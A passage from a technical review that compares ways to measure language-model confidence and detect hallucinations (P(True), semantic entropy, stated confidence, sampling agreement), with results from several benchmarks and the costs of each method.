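The models in that comparison were post-trained, so P(True) can still rank answers fairly well after post-training. Its calibration is much worse, with confidence and accuracy differing by about 20 percentage points on average.

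Kadavath and colleagues had already found poor calibration in a brief test of a post-trained model on multiple-choice questions. They largely corrected it by raising the temperature to 2.5, which makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options, for example, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 become 0.86 and 0.14. Applying this correction to P(True) would leave AUROC unchanged. They cautioned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that changing the temperature cannot fix.

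*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for the loss of calibration. Suppose a base model gives its top answers a probability of 70%, but only 60% of them are right. It could predict its training text better by lowering that probability, so training pushes it towards calibration. Training that rewards preferred answers does not push the model towards calibration in this way.

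Their experiments, more than 650 in total, support this. They sampled 50 answers per question and measured confidence as the share that matched the most common answer. Base models were well calibrated when they answered without writing out their reasoning, while post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version trained on example answers was still fairly well calibrated, but calibration worsened after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

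In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions, and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Errors with a confidence of at least 95% were 10 to 35 times as common after post-training, rising from at most 0.5% of questions to between 2.5% and 9.3%.

Confident correct answers also became more common, but by a smaller amount. Based on the published counts, about 3 to 4% of the base models' confident answers were wrong, compared with 11 to 26% for the post-trained models. A 95% threshold that was safe for a base model may therefore let through many errors after post-training.

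The exact multiples are uncertain because the counts vary between the paper's tables. For Qwen3-8B, one table has confident errors rising from 50 to 1,768, and another from 92 to 924. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but with a bare question, three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions.

Many of these errors also recur when the model is sampled again. At a temperature of 0.7, the post-trained version of Mistral-7B repeated 68.4% of its confident errors identically, and that of Qwen3-8B repeated 72.3%. At a temperature of 1, the figures fell to 44% and 50%.

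Asking models to revise their answers did not reliably remove confident errors. Huang and colleagues showed models their own answers and told them to correct any errors or say they did not know. This eliminated only 6 to 7% of the confident errors of Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO dropped 99.5% of its confident errors, but also 98% of its confident correct answers.

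### Does semantic entropy still work after post-training?

Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on post-trained ones. This seems to conflict with the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found on models that were also post-trained.

The 0.51 was probably measured only on confident answers. It appears in a passage about resampling confident errors. The paper's detailed results for a similar check, self-consistency, also come from 500 right and 500 wrong answers, all with a confidence of at least 95%. Self-consistency scored 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B on these answers. The paper does not state which questions were used for the base models' 0.78, so the two figures may not be comparable.

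A low score on confident answers is expected, because the selection leaves out most of the questions on which samples would disagree. Token probabilities still had some value within the selected group, where the measure Huang and colleagues used to select the answers scored 0.661 and 0.723.

Semantic entropy can work well on post-trained models when answers aren't selected this way. Farquhar and colleagues scored it on all of a model's answers, confident or not, which probably explains their much higher figure.

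However, selection does not explain every poor result. The review *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (2025) tests semantic entropy on three newer post-trained models, including GPT-5.2. The scores were only 0.54 to 0.62 on trivia and 0.51 to 0.60 on Google queries.

Differences in post-training may account for some of this variation. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) counted the TruthfulQA questions on which all of a model's samples had the same meaning, making semantic entropy useless. These were 1.0% of questions for the Qwen3-14B base model and 28.5% for the post-trained one, but only 0.5 to 5.5% for post-trained models from other families.

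The count also depends on how the answers are grouped. In a larger test of a post-trained model, Liu found complete agreement on 40% of questions when grouping answers by shared words, and on 79% when grouping them by a numerical measure of how similar their meanings are.

Users can run the same count on their own model, without an answer key, by drawing ten samples for each of a few hundred typical questions. If all ten samples agree on a large share of the questions, semantic entropy will miss any errors on those questions, even if it scored well on another model.

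## Asking for a stated confidence, and combining it with sampling

A model that gives the same answer in all ten samples may still write that it is only 60% sure. Verbalized confidence can therefore help where semantic entropy is zero, and it adds only a few words to the output. Its main weakness is that many models state high confidence whether or not they are right.

### How to ask

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) was an early study of the method. Tian and colleagues (2023) later found that post-trained models could state well-calibrated confidence, but Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that many models overstated their confidence. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these two results.

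*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks the model to answer each multiple-choice question with a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100 for its confidence, in a fixed format that software can read. The prompt explains that 100 means certain, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a short line of reasoning first and then give a probability for every option. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses ten levels that combine a phrase with a range, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)".

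Asking for confidence in a more elaborate way seems to help little. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* compares six ways of asking, using three open reasoning models. A plain request for an answer and a confidence score had an AUROC of 0.732 in mathematics, 0.772 in science and 0.700 in the humanities. Asking the model to check its reasoning first gave 0.708, 0.770 and 0.706. The worst method was a second pass in which the model searched its own reasoning for hedging words (0.676, 0.720 and 0.680).

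If the model reasons before it answers, its stated confidence can be more useful than the probability of the answer token. The model may have already chosen C in its reasoning, which makes the token "C" almost certain whether or not C is right. Michael and colleagues compared the two measures on GPT-4o and two Llama models. Token probabilities were generally higher than stated confidence, and in most cases slightly worse calibrated.

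Stated numbers are coarse, however, so many right and wrong answers have the same score. In the same study, 91% of the numbers from models without extended reasoning were multiples of five. Yoon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct put more than 80% of its trivia answers in the top two of the ten confidence levels.

Anyone who runs such a test must also decide how to handle refusals. ffrench-Constant and colleagues replaced each refusal or unreadable reply with a random answer at 25% confidence, because leaving them out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better. Michael and colleagues left out unusable replies and kept only the questions that every model had answered, which cut their set of law-school logic questions from 230 to 86. Models may also refuse for reasons other than uncertainty. Most refusals in ConfidenceBench came from questions about the wording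 of books, which some models declined on copyright grounds.

### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench has 200 private questions in four equal groups: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, words at specific places in well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran each of 15 models three times. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question also took the test.

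Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence.

The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so that baseline is less meaningful than it looks. A model that got half the questions right and stated 50% confidence each time would score worse than the random guesser. A fairer baseline is the score each model would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question. If the accuracy is *a*, that score is *a*(1 − *a*). The last column below gives this score, calculated from the published accuracies.

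| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The two leaders tie on the Brier score, but Claude's confidence improves on what its accuracy alone would give by about twice as much as the other leader's does. The volunteer's confidence adds the most. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five models below the guessing baseline, but its stated confidence is still informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro's is no better than a constant, and Flash-Lite's is much worse. Flash-Lite nearly always stated either about 25% or between 80 and 100%, and its accuracy hardly differed between the two.

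On the unknowable questions, good models tended to write 25% even though they guessed right considerably more often. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it defines 25 as guessing. The test is also multiple-choice, so it gives limited evidence about hallucinations in free-form answers. Newer models have since come out, so the ranking is more useful for showing how widely models differ than for choosing one.

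### Too confident on hard questions, not confident enough on easy ones

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%, but whether they were overconfident or underconfident, and by how much, depended on the questions. GPT-4o's stated confidence was 86% on the law-school logic questions, where it got 36% right, and 79% on a school reading test, where it got 93% right.

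Such comparisons mix difficulty with subject matter, so the researchers built a test called LifeEval that varies only the difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any guess. For example, if the model guesses 78, with a five-year margin, for a man who has reached 25, the tables show how likely such a man is to die between 73 and 83.

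With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Stated confidence therefore rose by only 46 percentage points, while the true probability rose by 82. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. One explanation is statistical. If confidence follows accuracy only loosely, it will be too high where accuracy is very low and too low where accuracy is very high.

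A fixed correction, such as subtracting ten points from every stated confidence, would make the numbers less accurate on easy questions. A user who wants to read the numbers as probabilities needs to calibrate them using answers labelled correct or incorrect, on questions about as hard as the real ones.

One of the six sets resembles a hallucination check. Each model was given a passage, a question and an answer described as its own, and had to state how likely the answer was to be correct. Of the answers, 52% were correct. OpenAI's o3 gave an average confidence of 54%, with an ECE of only 0.02, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave an average of 96%, with an ECE of 0.45. Claude's result is more worrying because the passage was in view, which made this partly a reading test.

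### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

Both o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 are reasoning models, so reasoning evidently does not guarantee good calibration. Published findings seem to conflict on whether it helps.

Yoon and colleagues compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, mostly at 32 billion parameters, on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. The exact count is doubtful because two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, have identical figures throughout the main results, probably through a copying error. Zeng and colleagues also found that reasoning models were better calibrated on mathematics, science and logic, but on factual questions the smaller reasoning models they tested were generally worse calibrated than ordinary ones.

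Both studies use Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Each cell below lists the ordinary model first and the reasoning model second.

| Questions | Study | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | Yoon and colleagues | 72%, 73% | 0.129, 0.042 | 0.769, 0.782 |
| Google queries (NonambigQA) | Yoon and colleagues | 52%, 49% | 0.297, 0.195 | 0.720, 0.749 |
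| Current facts (FreshQA) | Zeng and colleagues | 35%, 36% | 0.438, 0.483 | 0.732, 0.769 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | Zeng and colleagues | 5%, 7% | 0.623, 0.702 | 0.615, 0.611 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | Zeng and colleagues | 39%, 63% | 0.411, 0.217 | 0.603, 0.798 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | Zeng and colleagues | 10%, 66% | 0.752, 0.240 | 0.695, 0.813 |

The conflict is mostly about ECE on hard factual questions. AUROC, which matters more for picking out wrong answers, rose or stayed about the same on every dataset. In mathematics and science, part of the improvement in ECE comes from higher accuracy, because a model that always states 90% looks much better calibrated once it gets most answers right. The trivia result is stronger evidence that reasoning itself helps, because accuracy hardly changed.

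Refusals explain some of the rest. Zeng and colleagues measured calibration only on questions that a model attempted. On the two factual datasets, the ordinary Qwen model declined to answer 2,492 times and the reasoning model 76 times. The reasoning model's score therefore includes many questions that the ordinary model declined, and these were probably harder. Losing those refusals is itself a problem because "I don't know" is a useful warning, and the extra answers brought little or no gain in accuracy.

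Model size may matter too. The full DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer less often than its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3 (81 times against 480), but was better calibrated on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.324 against 0.515. Yoon and colleagues likewise found that the advantage of reasoning models grew with size.

LifeEval gives similar evidence. The five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six. Three of the five often seemed to recall the life tables from training, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no sign of this and still had an ECE of 0.040.

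Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that reasoning for longer made models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, especially on questions they got wrong. This is compatible with the other findings, since some reasoning can be better than none without more always being better. Yoon and colleagues found no reliable gain when they forced models to continue reasoning. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, and was 0.121 at high effort. The questions a model still gets wrong after long reasoning may also be ones where it has found a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

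How the model reasons seems to matter more than how long it reasons. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning to keep only the steps leading to the final answer and remove the alternatives it had considered and rejected. On trivia, the ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about as bad as with no reasoning (0.150). Removing only the model's discussion of its own confidence had a small effect (0.063).

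Ordinary models can benefit too. Adding three examples of exploratory reasoning to the prompt lowered GLM-4-32B's ECE on trivia from 0.150 to 0.029 and raised its AUROC from 0.631 to 0.796. This requires only a longer prompt and a longer reply, so it is worth trying before methods that need more computation.

Asking a model to review its own reasoning is less dependable. Mei and colleagues gave models their earlier reasoning and asked them to find flaws in it and state a new confidence level. In one example, the model had dated an artwork to 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct date was 1969. The review identified rough biographical guesses in the reasoning, and the model lowered its confidence to 20%. Such reviews improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

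### Combining stated confidence with agreement

Stated confidence and agreement between samples can be averaged into one score. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* gives a simple recipe:

1. Ask the question *K* times, each time requesting an answer and a confidence level.
2. Take the most common answer, choosing at random if there is a tie.
3. Calculate the agreement, the share of samples that gave this answer.
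4. Average the stated confidence over those samples only.
5. Take the mean of the two numbers.

Suppose two samples give the same answer, with stated confidences of 60% and 70%. The agreement is 1 and the average confidence is 0.65, so the score is (1 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.825. If the answers differ, the agreement is 0.5 and the score is 0.55 or 0.60, depending on which answer wins the tie. The score is useful for ranking answers, but 0.825 does not mean an 82.5% chance of being right. The reported results cover only AUROC, not calibration.

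They tested the recipe on three open reasoning models of 8 to 30 billion parameters and 17 sets of questions, mostly multiple-choice. These are the average AUROC values:

| Score | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
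| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two samples with the combined score beat eight samples with either signal alone. This greatly reduces the computation needed for reasoning models, because every sample includes long reasoning. Six further samples added 0.04 in mathematics and about 0.02 elsewhere. The exact weights hardly mattered, as long as both signals were included.

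Combining the two signals works because they initially rank answers quite differently. Their correlation was lowest with few samples and in mathematics, where combining them also helped most. The correlation rose as the number of samples grew, so each signal added less to the other.

Performance was weaker than average in some areas. On law questions, the AUROC of stated confidence was only 0.574 with one sample and 0.594 with eight. The combined score reached 0.654 with two samples, slightly below the 0.668 from agreement alone with eight. The combined score can also be high for self-consistent errors, and is 0.95 if both samples give the same wrong answer at 90% confidence. For free-form answers, the user also has to decide which answers match in meaning, as with semantic entropy.

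### How the methods compare in performance and cost

The studies so far used different models and questions, so their figures are hard to compare. OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, applies all its detectors to the same answers. The table shows the average AUROC over its 17 datasets, which include questions, summaries, code and tool use. The last column gives the time to check up to 100 answers from the smallest model on one graphics processor, including the time to generate any extra text.

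| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.638 | 0.595 | 0.618 | 11 s |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.679 | 0.696 | 0.625 | 0.622 | 441 s |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.693 | 0.719 | 0.593 | 0.604 | 444 s |
| Semantic entropy | 0.621 | 0.603 | 0.588 | 0.584 | 444 s |
| P(True) | 0.672 | 0.697 | 0.718 | 0.706 | 174 s |
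| Average token probability | 0.664 | 0.732 | 0.648 | 0.686 | 4.5 s |

P(True) did best on the Qwen models. Average token probability beat semantic entropy on all four models with about a hundredth of the compute, so it is worth trying before generating samples if token probabilities are available.

Li and colleagues found much lower average scores for semantic entropy than the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported, but they used five samples instead of ten, a different entailment classifier and a much wider range of tasks. Scores were 0.71 to 0.79 on trivia, but mostly between 0.50 and 0.62 on mathematics problems with written-out solutions. The low averages are therefore stronger evidence against using semantic entropy on long or structured output than against using it on short factual answers.

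Li and colleagues tested stated confidence under unfavorable conditions. They asked for it in a separate query after the answer and required a number with no other text, so the model had no room to reason about its confidence. They counted unreadable replies as 50%. The extra output averaged three tokens per answer, compared with 224 for the methods that draw five samples.

The ranking changed on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, which Li and colleagues tested on seven of the datasets. Stated confidence beat the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT on all seven, averaging 0.707 against 0.645. With Llama-3.1-8B on the same datasets, stated confidence had averaged 0.685 and SelfCheckGPT 0.702, so the reversal came mostly from SelfCheckGPT getting worse. That would fit the finding by Tan and colleagues that larger models repeat a greater share of their errors. P(True) was still ahead of both on the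 70B model, averaging 0.740.
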